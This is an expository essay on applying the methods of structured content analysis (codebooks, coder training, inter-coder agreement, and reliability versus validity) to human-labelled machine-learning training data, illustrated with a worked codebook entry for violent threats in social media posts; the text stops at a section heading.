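# Structured content analysis and the reliability of machine-learning training data

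## Structured content analysis and the argument for applying it to training labels

Structured content analysis is a social science method for turning texts, images, recordings and other unstructured material into categories that researchers can count. Trained people sort the material by written rules, and the researcher measures how far they agree with one another. Communication scholars use it, for example, to study violence on television or the tone of election coverage.

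Much of machine learning depends on similar work. Before a program can learn to recognise hate speech, somebody usually has to read thousands of posts and record which ones are hateful. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) argued that such labelling closely resembles structured content analysis, or is a form of it, and deserves the same care.

The two fields have different words for the same things. A coder is a person or, more recently, a model that assigns categories to items. Machine-learning papers also use the terms annotator, labeller or rater. The coding unit is the material that receives one category, such as a sentence, a post or a whole article, and the label is the category the coder assigns to it. The codebook contains the written definitions, rules and examples that coders follow. The construct is the abstract concept that the labels are meant to measure,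 such as hatefulness or helpfulness.

### Definition and history

Macnamara, in *Content analysis*, begins the history of content analysis in 1743, when the Swedish state church examined ninety unsanctioned hymns for blasphemy, mainly by counting words and phrases and looking at their context. The church found no significant difference from the approved hymns. According to Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, the term "content analysis" first appeared in print in 1940, and the method developed in the group around the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who directed a research division on wartime communications.

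Lasswell complained that in earlier work, readers characterised newspapers or speeches without stating their criteria or checking their judgements against those of other trained people. The group treated agreement between coders as an extremely serious problem. It recommended intensive training and detailed rules, and wanted researchers to consider the level of agreement when deciding whether to adopt a coding scheme. Most of the present protocol was therefore in place before Bernard Berelson published the first general textbook in 1952.

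Berelson defined content analysis as a technique for the "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Manifest content is what is explicit in the text, such as how often a word occurs, while latent content is what a reader infers. In Macnamara's example, a government describes its health policy only by its economic effects, and a reader may infer a neoliberal outlook that no single word expresses. The early methodologists advised against coding latent content, partly because coders agree less often about it.

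Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, dropped that restriction. Krippendorff (1980), in *Validity in content analysis*, described the method as replicable and valid ways of "making inferences from observed communications to their context". This definition replaces description with inference and omits the words "quantitative" and "manifest". The 2004 edition of his influential textbook, excerpted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, goes further. It holds that texts have no qualities independent of a reader and that all reading is fundamentally qualitative, even if somebody later converts the result into numbers. The broader definition is the one that matters for machine learning, because hatefulness, sarcasm and helpfulness are latent qualities, and counting words can't settle whether a post has them.

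The structured form of the method, also called closed coding, fixes the list of categories before the main coding begins. Interpretive forms leave the list open. In grounded theory, for example, the researcher develops categories while reading the material and may keep several readings of one passage. Franzosi distinguishes the two approaches by their division of labour: in structured work, the investigator designs the scheme and coders who know little of the theory behind it apply it, while in qualitative work, data are gathered and analysed together. The categories of a structured study need not come from theory, though. Most researchers read some of the texts, draft categories, adjust them until most texts fit, and then fix them for the main coding.

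A classifier is a program that sorts items into a finite list of classes, so its labels almost have to be of the structured kind. Geiger and colleagues therefore leave interpretive methods out of their argument.

### The steps of the protocol

Textbooks divide the work differently, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. The researcher states the construct and decides what counts as one coding unit.
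2. The researcher writes the codebook, with a definition for each category and examples, above all for borderline cases.
3. Coders train. They practise on real items, ask questions and hear where they went wrong; reading a manual alone is instruction, and most content analysts want more than that.
4. In a pilot, coders label a trial batch that stays out of the final data, and the researcher rewrites the rules that caused trouble. Training and pilot often run together.
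5. Two or more coders label the same units without consulting each other. They may do this for all the material or for a random sample.
6. The researcher computes an agreement statistic from these independent labels, commonly a chance-corrected coefficient, which subtracts the agreement one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the items.
7. Reconciliation turns the several labels for each unit into one, by majority vote, by discussion or by the decision of a senior person.
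8. The researcher reports all of this, with the codebook and the agreement figures.

The order of the sixth and seventh steps is essential. Coders who have discussed an item will agree about it, so their agreement is not evidence about the codebook. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff's guide for users of a text-coding program, lists other ways to inflate agreement figures: recruiting coders among close acquaintances, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, or letting them settle doubts by consensus while coding. In each case the coders share knowledge that is not in the written instructions, so a new team with the same codebook would probably agree less.

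Geiger and colleagues used structured content analysis for their own study of machine-learning papers, and their experience shows how hard the independence rule is to keep. After two weeks of training on papers outside the dataset, five students coded the same papers each week in separate spreadsheets. The team then met to discuss disagreements, and its leader had the final say. In the first round, all coders agreed in 66.67% of cases, averaged over the questions. The team revised its scheme, at least two members re-examined every paper, and agreement rose to 84.80%. But in this second round the coders could see a summary of the first-round labels. The gain may come partly from clearer rules and partly from that summary, and we cannot tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

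### What machine learning does with labels

A content analyst counts the finished labels and draws conclusions from the totals, while a machine-learning developer uses them to train a model. In supervised learning, a model derives a rule from examples with known answers. Suppose a developer has 10,000 posts, each labeled "hateful" or "not hateful". The developer sets aside 2,000 of them at random and gives the model the other 8,000, the training set. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels on those posts as closely as possible.

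The model may match the labels on the training posts only because it memorised them, so the developer runs it on the 2,000 held-out posts, the test set, and compares its outputs with those posts' labels. If 1,800 match, the model's accuracy is 90%.

The labels used as correct answers in training and testing are called the gold standard or ground truth, terms that make them sound more reliable than they may be. An accuracy of 90% means that the model gave the same label as the coders for nine posts in ten. The model classified those posts correctly as hateful or not hateful only if the coders' labels were correct.

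### Reliability and validity

Krippendorff's guide distinguishes three measures of reliability by the errors each can detect. Stability is how consistently one coder labels the same items when coding them again. It detects only a coder's inconsistency over time, but even this can be considerable. Geiger and colleagues cite an examination of 17 crowdsourced sentiment datasets, none of which had a self-agreement above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the datasets scored below 0.5.

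Reproducibility is how far different coders, working independently from the same codebook, give the same labels. Content analysts usually mean reproducibility when they say "reliability" without qualification. Testing it detects individual inconsistency and differences in how coders understand the items or the rules. Accuracy is agreement with a trusted standard, and testing it can also reveal biases that all the coders share.

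Accuracy would be the best evidence of the three, but Krippendorff points out that trusted standards are rare, and that where one exists for all the material there is no need to code it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore treat reproducibility as the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. They say the units tested should be a random sample of the material, or close to one, and the coders should be ordinary enough that another researcher could find similar people elsewhere. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, routinely report accuracy. They also use the word to mean agreement with a standard, but that standard is often just the coders' own output.

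Validity is how far the labels capture the construct. Labels can be highly reproducible without being valid. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) takes an example from work by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which a US medical dataset used the cost of each patient's care as the label for how ill the patient was. Any two people who read the same accounts would enter the same figure. But African American patients have historically had different access to medical care, so cost was a poor guide to how ill they were, and a model trained on these labels was biased against them.

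Low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does not ensure it. Suppose that every item has exactly one correct category and that two coders disagree on 20% of the items. At least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 10%. However, two coders who agree on every item may still be wrong about all of them, for instance because an unclear definition misled both in the same way.

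Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, dispute the assumption that calculation starts from. Some texts give too few clues to their meaning, and others carry several meanings at once, so two coders can choose different categories without either being wrong. A researcher who narrows the rules until they agree makes the coding more reliable but less valid. This hardly matters when coders label whether a photo shows a cat, but it matters more when they classify a politician's deliberately ambiguous remark.

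### The argument in premises

Neither of the two papers by Geiger and colleagues sets out its case formally. It comes down to something like this, with the first two premises from the 2020 paper and the third from the 2021 follow-up:

1. Labelling items for a supervised model is measurement by human judgement.
2. Content analysis has procedures for such measurement, which researchers have tested in use and refined over decades.
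3. The usual check in machine learning is a score on held-out data. The labels in that test set come from the same process as the training labels and share their flaws, so the score cannot expose those flaws.

The conclusion is that people who make training labels should adopt the procedures of content analysis, or at least describe their work in those terms.

The first premise covers much, but not all, of supervised learning. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as human labelling. They included cases where researchers used a doctor's diagnosis of high blood pressure as the label, but not cases where researchers ran a script to flag every reading above a threshold. People who judge items one at a time fit the description of the coder that Franzosi takes from Markoff and colleagues, as an instrument of measurement.

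However, the content analyst wants a correct proportion or trend, while the developer wants a model that performs well on new items and may be able to tolerate errors that would ruin a small study. Baden and colleagues mention work on "weak supervision", which extracts a usable signal from poor labels if the errors have little structure. Labeling training data is therefore similar work to content analysis, but it does not necessarily need the same numerical standards of agreement.

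For the second premise, the history is good evidence that the procedures have had long use. It is weaker evidence that every step improves the labels, and it doesn't show whether better labels make better models. The protocol also includes a test of the codebook, since coders who cannot apply it consistently will produce a low agreement figure. Content analysis has its own lapses, however. Franzosi remarks that studies in the field typically find high agreement when they report it, which raises doubts about the studies that don't.

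The third premise is the most specific to machine learning, and a 2016 classifier illustrates it. Wu and Zhang claimed that their model could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces with very high accuracy. The photos of criminals were prison mugshots, and the others came from professional networking profiles. People generally smile in profile photos but not in mugshots, and Bergstrom and West argued that the model was in effect a smile detector. Any photos held out from that collection for testing come from the same two sources, so a smile detector would pass the test as easily as a real detector of criminality.

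This premise applies only to systematic error, meaning error with a pattern that a model can learn. Random slips by coders lower the score, because even a perfect model will fail to match some of the test labels. But if coders consistently mark harmless posts in some dialect as hateful, a model that copies the mistake scores higher than one that avoids it. The premise also applies only to test sets drawn from the same data as the training set. A second team's labels, or a person reading through the model's outputs, might reveal errors that don't show in the score, and Geiger and colleagues write only that such flaws are difficult to identify within the usual way of working.

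A gap in the argument is that its most striking cases are failures of validity rather than reliability. No coders disagreed about the health costs or about where the photos came from, so an agreement statistic would have been close to perfect in both cases. The protocol might have helped at its first step, where somebody has to state the construct and ask whether the proposed label measures it. Similarly, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool learned from managers' past hiring decisions and reproduced their preference for men. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the classifier might have been quite different if a diverse team of trained personnel specialists had relabelled the résumés with non-discrimination in mind. That seems right, but it is a conjecture, and most of the improvement would come from asking the coders a better question.

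### A weak and a strong version

The weak version of the conclusion is that researchers should report who the coders were, what instructions they had, how many of them labelled each item, how often they agreed and how disagreements were handled. The strong version is that researchers should follow the protocol, with a written codebook, coder training, independent double coding and an agreement statistic that meets some standard.

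The weak version needs little more than the first and third premises. If a test score cannot show that the labels are reliable, readers need another reason to trust them, and the obvious place to look is a description of how they were produced. Geiger and colleagues propose the old principle of replicability as a rule of thumb. A reader with enough resources and access to similar coders should be able to repeat the labelling from the paper alone. Nearly a quarter of the papers in their sample that had produced new labels did not even indicate who the coders were. A fuller description would take perhaps a page of text, or an appendix.

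The strong version of the argument also needs the second premise and a judgement that the benefit is worth the labour. Both papers concede that discussing every disagreement reduced the number of items the team could code. The benefit also varies with the task, and the 2020 paper treats the scarcity of training sessions in its sample as a minor concern because many tasks probably require none.

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues, who advocate the protocol, would also fail a strict reading of it. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.356 across the questions, below both the cutoff of 0.8 that Baden and colleagues attribute to Krippendorff and the 0.67 that they describe as a common compromise. Geiger and colleagues reply that lopsided answers depress the coefficient, that most disagreements arose because one coder had spotted a passage the others had missed, and that discussion and a final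 check by the team leader corrected these. This defence is plausible for long research papers, but anyone who wants to make the protocol compulsory would have to decide which such defences to accept.

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues asked researchers to take as much care with labelling as they now take with performance scores, and warned against treating a checklist as an end in itself. In 2021 they called their criteria "necessary but not sufficient" for confidence in a labelled dataset, and rejected a single standard for every field. These two statements are in some tension, since a criterion that is necessary everywhere is already a universal minimum. Probably the best reading is that the same questions apply in every field but the acceptable answers vary. One attentive coder per picture may be enough to separate cats from dogs. Identifying the breed takes more knowledge, and with medical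 scans, where practising radiologists have an error rate of about 3 to 5%, there is a case for having several experts label each image independently.

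## Writing the codebook

When a codebook leaves a gap, each coder fills it with their own interpretation, and the same label ends up covering several concepts. Much of the work of writing a codebook is finding these gaps before the main coding starts. The work begins with deciding what the construct is.

### From concept to label

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the route from an idea to a recorded value into four levels. The background concept is all the meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy" or "threat". Researchers choose among these meanings and write an explicit definition, the systematised concept. From this they derive indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases. In content analysis, the indicators are the codebook's rules, and applying them to the material produces the scores, which are the labels. When a rule produces labels that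 look wrong, researchers may move back up the levels to rewrite the rule or amend the systematised concept.

The background concept of a threat of violence on social media covers promises to hurt somebody, hints meant to frighten and perhaps predictions of bloodshed. A team that wants to warn the police about attacks might define a threat as a post in which "the author states an intention to injure someone". A researcher who studies why people leave politics might prefer "a reasonable target would feel in danger". Both definitions are defensible, but they lead to different labels. "I know which school your children go to" would probably be a threat only under the second, because it states no intention to injure anyone but would frighten most parents.

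Adcock and Collier use the levels to separate two kinds of complaint. Suppose an index gives Mexico five out of ten for democracy in the years before its long-ruling party lost the presidency in 2000. A critic may object that the index applies its own definition badly, which is a problem of measurement validity, or may reject the definition, perhaps because it ignores economic equality. The second complaint is a dispute about concepts, which no agreement statistic can settle, and Adcock and Collier want scholars to argue it separately from measurement validity.

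*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) calls hate speech a contested concept. Some definitions depend on the speaker's intention, others on the content and form of the words or the effect on the victim, and researchers frequently conflate hate speech with toxicity, offensive language or racism. Two datasets can therefore use the same label for different things, and a developer who merges them trains a model on inconsistent labels. According to the survey, a classifier also has access only to the text. If the definition depends on the speaker's intention, coders may use information that the model lacks.

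A one-sentence definition of a concept is rarely enough. Adcock and Collier call stopping there a common mistake, and want researchers to describe the concept's dimensions and how it differs from related concepts. Concepts related to a threat include insults, wishes that somebody would come to harm, calls for others to attack, and reports of past violence. Most of the posts that coders disagree about are borderline cases between a threat and one of these.

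### Units and categories

The coding unit determines what a label can refer to. If coders label single sentences, the first sentence of the post "He said he'd kill me. I've called the police" looks like a threat. If they label whole threads, one threat among 200 harmless replies puts the label on the entire thread, which gives a model little information about which words mattered. Moderators usually remove posts, so the post is the natural unit for a moderation tool.

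Codebook writers must also decide how much surrounding material coders may read. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of people's conversations with an AI agent, coders labelled one turn at a time but saw the two turns before it. This helps coders understand short replies. But if the finished model will receive each post alone, some labels will depend on information it doesn't have. For example, "See you Tuesday, then" may be a threat or a lunch appointment, depending on the earlier messages.

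The categories should be exhaustive, so that every unit fits at least one, and mutually exclusive, so that no unit fits more than one. A residual category such as "none of these" makes them exhaustive. Making them mutually exclusive is harder, because a unit such as "You people are vermin and I'll be waiting outside" is both an insult and a threat. The researcher can set an order of precedence, such as threat before insult, or replace the single choice with separate yes-or-no questions.

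*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) concerns a set of tweets whose original coders could not label a tweet as both "hate speech" and "offensive language". The research team thought this too restrictive and too difficult for coders. It collected new labels using five form layouts. One put all the options on a single screen, while others split the questions across two screens or changed their order. The team then trained separate models on the labels from each layout and found that the layout affected the models' performance. A researcher who publishes a codebook should therefore include the form on which coders recorded their answers.

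When a codebook needs many categories, borrowing a scheme that others have tested can save work. *Coding a Training Set*, a textbook chapter on labelling text by hand, describes how the political scientist Amber Boydstun sorted 31,034 front-page stories from *The New York Times*. She used the codebook of the Policy Agendas Project, which has 27 major topics and 225 subtopics, and added more explicit instructions to suit newspaper articles. The chapter also mentions flowcharts, which help coders navigate a hierarchy of this size.

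### A worked entry

In a 1998 article on codebooks for research teams, MacQueen and colleagues proposed a standard format for each entry: the name of the code, a short definition, a full definition, guidance on when to use the code, guidance on when not to use it, and examples. The short definition reminds coders of a rule they already know. The guidance on when not to use the code is especially important because it distinguishes the concept from neighbouring ones.

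Suppose the first draft for the threat code is one line: "Code Yes if the post threatens violence." This only repeats the name. Two sensible coders could split on each of these posts:

- "My brother ate the last of my birthday cake. I'm going to murder him."
- "'I'll put you in hospital.' That's what he sent me last night, and the police still haven't rung back."
- "Come near my sister again and I'll break your legs."

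The birthday post is a joke, but its words state an intention to kill. A coder who goes by the words will answer Yes, and one who goes by the evident meaning will answer No. The researcher could settle this by having coders answer No if the harm is so far out of proportion to the grievance that a stranger would not take the post as a plan. A laughing emoji or "just kidding" should not be enough by itself for a No, since people attach these to real threats too.

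The post about the police contains a threat made by someone other than the author. The rule is to code what the author threatens. Coders mark No if the author quotes a threat to report or condemn it, and Yes if the author adopts it ("he warned you, and I'll finish the job").

The researcher rules that a conditional threat is still a threat, so the label for the post about the sister is Yes. Without this rule, a coder may choose No because nothing will happen if the reader stays away, but blackmail is conditional in the same way.

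All three rules follow from the systematised concept of a stated intention to injure. The joker has no such intention, the quoted words express someone else's, and the angry brother or sister has one that depends on what the reader does. The entry might now look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | THREAT |
| Short definition | The author threatens to injure somebody. |
| Full definition | The author of the post states an intention to cause physical injury or death to a person or group, whether or not the author seems able to do it. |
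| When to use | Also use for threats that depend on a condition, and for other people's threats that the author adopts. |
| When not to use | Do not use for threats that the author only reports or condemns, or for exaggerations that a stranger would not take as a plan. |
| Clear example | "I'm coming to your office tomorrow and I'm bringing a knife." |
| Borderline, Yes | "Come near my sister again and I'll break your legs." |
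| Borderline, No | "My brother ate the last of my birthday cake. I'm going to murder him." |

Some judgement remains, for example about what a stranger would take as a plan. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) borrow a distinction from law and economics, between rules and standards, that helps in deciding how much judgement to leave. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard, which somebody has to interpret in each case. Rules take more work to write because the author must gather information in advance, but the work is worthwhile when similar cases recur often. Standards suit rare and varied cases that nobody could list beforehand.

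Rules suit the labelling of thousands of similar posts better than standards do. Laux and colleagues add that coders who get only a standard may turn it into a rule of their own, for instance that every picture of a bleeding person depicts violence. A stability test won't reveal such a rule, which shows up only when another coder has invented a different one.

### Piloting, freezing and recoding

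Because nobody can foresee every borderline case, *Coding a Training Set* recommends starting with a short preliminary codebook and having coders apply it to a first set of documents to find ambiguities and missing categories. The researcher revises the codebook and repeats the exercise until coders notice no more substantial ambiguities. The codebook is then final, and the coders apply it to fresh documents. This is done for the same reason that machine learning uses a held-out test set, since rules revised to fit one set of documents may not fit others.

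A pilot of the threat code would soon turn up a post like "Somebody should put a bullet in that referee." The writer wishes for violence, or perhaps calls for it, but doesn't claim to be planning any. The answer under the full definition is No, but many coders will hesitate to give the post the same label as one that doesn't mention violence. The researcher can add a line about such cases to "when not to use" and create a separate code for posts that wish or call for violence, which a moderation team may well want to find.

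*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* follows this sequence. Two coders labelled the same 40 turns, compared results and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then independently coded a fresh sample of 200 turns. Ten of the twelve fields reached at least .65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders that corrects for chance. *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026) instead reports agreement on the same 181 utterances before and after a revision. After the two coders discussed their disagreements and improved the wording, agreement on the study's most important category rose from moderate to substantial. Using the same utterances makes the two figures comparable, but the coders may have remembered what they decided in the discussion, so a fresh sample is a better test of whether the written text is enough.

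Setting a pass mark for each category also helps. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), coders tried version 1 of a codebook on 30 shared items. To pass, a category needed a kappa of 0.60, or 90% raw agreement where nearly all items had the same answer. Four of the eight categories failed, so the team amended the codebook and coded again under version 2. An average over all eight might have hidden the failures. Thirty items is a small sample, though, since each disagreement changes raw agreement by more than three percentage points.

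Some teams reject such tests between their own coders. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses 42 subcategories on which the coders reached consensus by discussion. It reports no agreement figure between humans, on the grounds that such a figure would reflect how ambiguous a definition was at the time of measurement, not the quality of the final definition. The study instead compares the human labels with those of a language model that had no part in writing the codebook. This partly addresses Krippendorff's worry about knowledge that coders share but never write down. However, agreement between the model and the team doesn't prove that two new people would apply the codebook the same way.

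Once the main coding begins, the researcher freezes the codebook and gives it a version number. If a rule has to change later, the earlier labels need checking against the new version. Suppose coders label 4,000 posts under a rule that marks conditional threats No, then another 6,000 after the researcher changes the rule to Yes. If 2% of the posts in each batch are conditional threats, the data contain 80 marked No and 120 marked Yes, and a model trained on the whole set gets contradictory labels for the same kind of post.

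Rechecking only the posts marked Yes would miss all 80, because they were marked No. Searching for the word "if" would find some of them, but not the one about the sister. Often the only safe course is to recode every post labeled under the earlier version, which is a good reason to pilot the codebook properly. Recording the version number beside each label at least lets the researcher see which labels are affected.

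The material being coded can change, as well as the rules. *Coding a Training Set* calls this data drift. New topics appear in a stream of news or posts, or old ones merge, and a codebook that was clear becomes ambiguous. If the researcher revises the codebook for the newer items, their labels may differ in meaning from those on the older items. The chapter suggests a final round of coding to test the reliability of the revised codebook.

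### Reliable rules that miss the concept

The easiest way to make coders agree is to remove the need for judgement. A codebook might include the rule "Code Yes if the post contains the word kill, murder, shoot or stab." Any two coders who apply it carefully will agree on every post, and a short script could do the same job. But the rule marks the cake joke and a photographer's "we shoot the wedding on Saturday" as threats, and it misses the threat about broken legs.

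Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe an inherent tension between replicability and validity. Mechanical procedures such as counting keywords are trivial to replicate but usually sacrifice validity, while more holistic judgement improves validity but leaves more to the reader's interpretation. They conclude that any codebook that is both usable and valid will keep some ambiguity, concentrated in certain texts.

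Researchers who revise a codebook until agreement passes a threshold can make it more mechanical without meaning to. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), coders labelled the basis of a chatbot's response as "principled" or as "capitulation". In a pilot on 30 interactions, their agreement on this label fell below the preset threshold of 0.7. The team then required a word-for-word quotation to support every "principled" label, made "capitulation" the default in ambiguous cases, and added a code for borderline cases that leaned towards capitulation. Kappa rose to 0.74 for one chatbot and 0.72 for another.

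Requiring a quotation probably improved the coding, because it made coders point to evidence. The default is more doubtful, because it makes uncertain coders agree whatever the text means and changes what the study counts. The paper acknowledges that the new rules are more conservative about "principled" labels, and says readers should treat its repair rates as upper bounds. But moving doubtful cases out of the "principled" category should make the count of principled responses too low, so "lower bound" seems the better description. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that coding every unclear text as zero can raise agreement but lower validity.

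Researchers can also seek agreement by asking coders factual questions, such as whether a post names a target or mentions a weapon, and combining the answers with a formula instead of asking for a verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023) found that models trained on factual labels gave significantly different judgements from models trained on normative labels, for which people had judged whether an item broke a rule. The effect could be larger than that of dataset size, which gets far more attention. If a model will decide whether posts violate a policy, it seems wise to ask coders that question and use the factual questions to help them answer it.

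### What experiments on instructions have found

Nakamura and colleagues tested a codebook revision as part of a wider comparison of human coders and language models. The three authors, all doctoral students, independently coded 100 records of American foreign policy deliberations during Cold War crises, deciding whether each was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. They had drafted their first codebook with a language model's help from the description in a published article, and it gave a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27. When they coded the same records again with a revised codebook, alpha rose to 0.64.

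Most of the recent language models in the study also came closer to the human labels with the revised version, but two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble applying a more complex codebook consistently. If so, the best length for a codebook depends on the person or model applying it.

The rise from 0.27 to 0.64 is large, but the design doesn't rule out causes other than the new codebook. The coders saw the same texts twice, and one of the team had written the revision, so they may have relied in the second round on an understanding that was not in the written text. The paper describes the new codebook as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. In the appendix, however, the two versions have nearly the same definition and rules, and the main difference is four example passages,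 two for each category. Both versions also include a warning that texts mixing politics and military affairs "may be hard to code", but neither includes instructions for coding them. If the written text caused the improvement, most of it probably came from the examples.

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of memory. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned online workers to the original or the revised version and had them label 20 of the texts. Alpha was 0.05 among the ten workers with the original and 0.36 among the twelve with the revision. Agreement between the workers and the three authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. So the revision made newcomers more consistent with one another, but there is no firm evidence that it brought them closer to what the authors meant.

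An earlier study of hate speech had a more discouraging result. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. A randomly chosen 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha was between .18 and .29 across the groups and questions, and showing the definition did not consistently raise it. Even six researchers who knew the definitions in the literature reached only .38 on a larger set of tweets.

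The definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. They also gave the same answer on hate speech and on banning in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think this suggests that people who saw the definition had partly aligned their own opinions with it.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants given Twitter's definition had received what Laux and colleagues call a standard. The definition was two sentences long. It prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, because of characteristics such as race or religion, and it banned accounts whose main purpose was to incite harm on those grounds. It contained no examples and no rule for borderline cases. Ross and colleagues mention the sentence "the refugees will live off our money", which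 is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but the definition doesn't make clear whether it is an attack.

In the largest of these experiments with human coders, Laux and colleagues asked 307 online workers to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not, using one of three sets of instructions. One set gave only the standard that an entrance must be "accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person". The full rules allowed no steps but accepted a doorstep or kerb of up to two centimetres, which workers could judge by eye. They also required every ramp to have a handrail. The incomplete rules left out the two-centimetre limit and the handrail requirement.

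Accuracy was 74.9% with the standard, 76.8% with the incomplete rules and 85.6% with the full rules. Workers took slightly longer with the full rules, 2.95 seconds per image against 2.56. But one of the researchers had written the answer key by applying the full rules. A worker with the standard who thought a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail was marked wrong, even if wheelchair users would have agreed with the worker. Most of the improvement came when workers received the details the key depended on. The experiment is good evidence that detailed rules convey a researcher's decisions to coders, but much weaker evidence that the labels became truer.

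Coders do not always use detailed instructions. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson (2025) gave two groups of 53 crowdworkers either detailed or minimal instructions for judging the sentiment of 252 sentences, many of them deliberately hard to interpret. Participants with detailed instructions often fell back on simplified approaches, though the detail may have helped with some kinds of sentence, such as rhetorical questions and statements that are good news for one party and bad news for another. These results favour a short set of rules for the cases on which coders disagree, rather than a long manual that covers everything.

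Together, the experiments give moderate support to the protocol's requirement for rules and examples, and little to the idea that a definition alone will make coders agree. None of the studies resolves the separate dispute over whether a subjective concept should have one rule for everybody.

### Bias from the instructions

Instructions can also introduce errors into the labels. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examines the examples that crowdworkers saw before they produced data for language-understanding tests. The researchers looked for phrases of two or more words that recurred in the examples, merged similar ones and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They found a small set of patterns, typically two to four words long, that workers can easily pick up and reproduce. They think their estimate of the resulting bias is too low because it ignores paraphrases and less obvious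 habits of style.

The same could happen with the threat code. If every positive example in the codebook contains "kill" or a weapon, coders may learn to look for those and overlook a threat to break someone's legs. A model trained on their labels would learn to make the same mistake, and a test set labelled from the same codebook would not reveal it. Varied positive examples and a negative example that contains "kill" would reduce this risk and take little effort to add.

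Ambiguous wording can have a similar effect. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model on a task where coders record opinions about particular aspects of something, such as a restaurant's service. Some coders systematically misread the guidelines, and the researchers concluded that the wording was still ambiguous in places. Coders who misread a guideline in the same way can still agree with each other, so a high agreement figure doesn't rule out shared misreadings. Asking a few coders to explain their labels might reveal them.

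Instructions also affect how language models classify text, though not always as intended. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) compared how models classified posts from several hate speech datasets with and without a definition based on each dataset's criteria. Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decisions. With one small model on one dataset, it corrected the classification of 7% of the texts but introduced errors in 14%. Across 28 comparisons, agreement with the datasets' labels improved significantly in eight and worsened significantly in eight. One possible reason is that the original coders had not followed the stated criteria very closely. A developer who compares only overall scores could miss almost all of these changes. For another model, nearly one decision in five changed while the score moved by less than a point.

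## Choosing, training and checking coders

A codebook works if people who did not help write it can use it to arrive at the same labels. A project's choice of coders, training and test items determines whether it can tell if its codebook works.

### Who does the coding

Most coders are researchers, students, subject experts or crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks from an online marketplace). Students have often done this work in the social sciences. *Coding a Training Set* quotes one political scientist's description of "legions of bored students" leafing through *The New York Times*.

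Researchers who code their own data need no hiring and understand the construct better than anyone, but their coding is a poor test of their codebook. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that reliability should depend on the written instructions rather than the coders, because anyone who repeats the study will use different people. The codebook's developer has in effect had more training than the other coders and may apply it differently. Lacy and colleagues ask for at least two coders, preferably three, including at least one who did not develop the codebook.

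Suppose the two people who wrote the threat code apply it to the post "You'd better watch yourself." Both answer No, because they decided over lunch some weeks ago that vague warnings don't count. The entry has no rule about vague warnings, so a newcomer might well answer Yes. The two coders agree because of that earlier conversation, so their agreement is not evidence about the codebook.

In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, the three authors agreed with one another much better than online workers did using the same revised codebook. The authors' unwritten knowledge may explain some of this gap, but the workers may also have been less careful. In the 2020 study by Geiger and colleagues, all the student coders were also authors, and the same team revised and applied the scheme.

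This doesn't make the authors' labels worse, and if the unwritten rule is sensible, their labels may be more valid than a newcomer's. But their agreement figure doesn't show whether other people could extend the dataset, which matters to a developer who will need another 50,000 labels next year. *Coding a Training Set* accepts that researchers sometimes have to code their own data because they lack money or qualified people. Adding even one outsider helps, because the researcher can then compare how often the outsider agrees with each author and how often the authors agree with each other.

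The Manifesto Project codes the election programmes of political parties. According to *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002), each member of the research group at first collected his or her own data, and the group relied on intensive discussion to keep the coding reliable. From 1989 the project had money to hire coders, who worked from a handbook that included a reliability test for training.

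Experts are the obvious choice when coding requires knowledge that won't fit in a codebook, as with medical scans. A fair test of reliability then needs a second expert from the same profession, since only another expert could repeat the work. A student's failure to use the codebook wouldn't show that it was flawed.

### The training cycle

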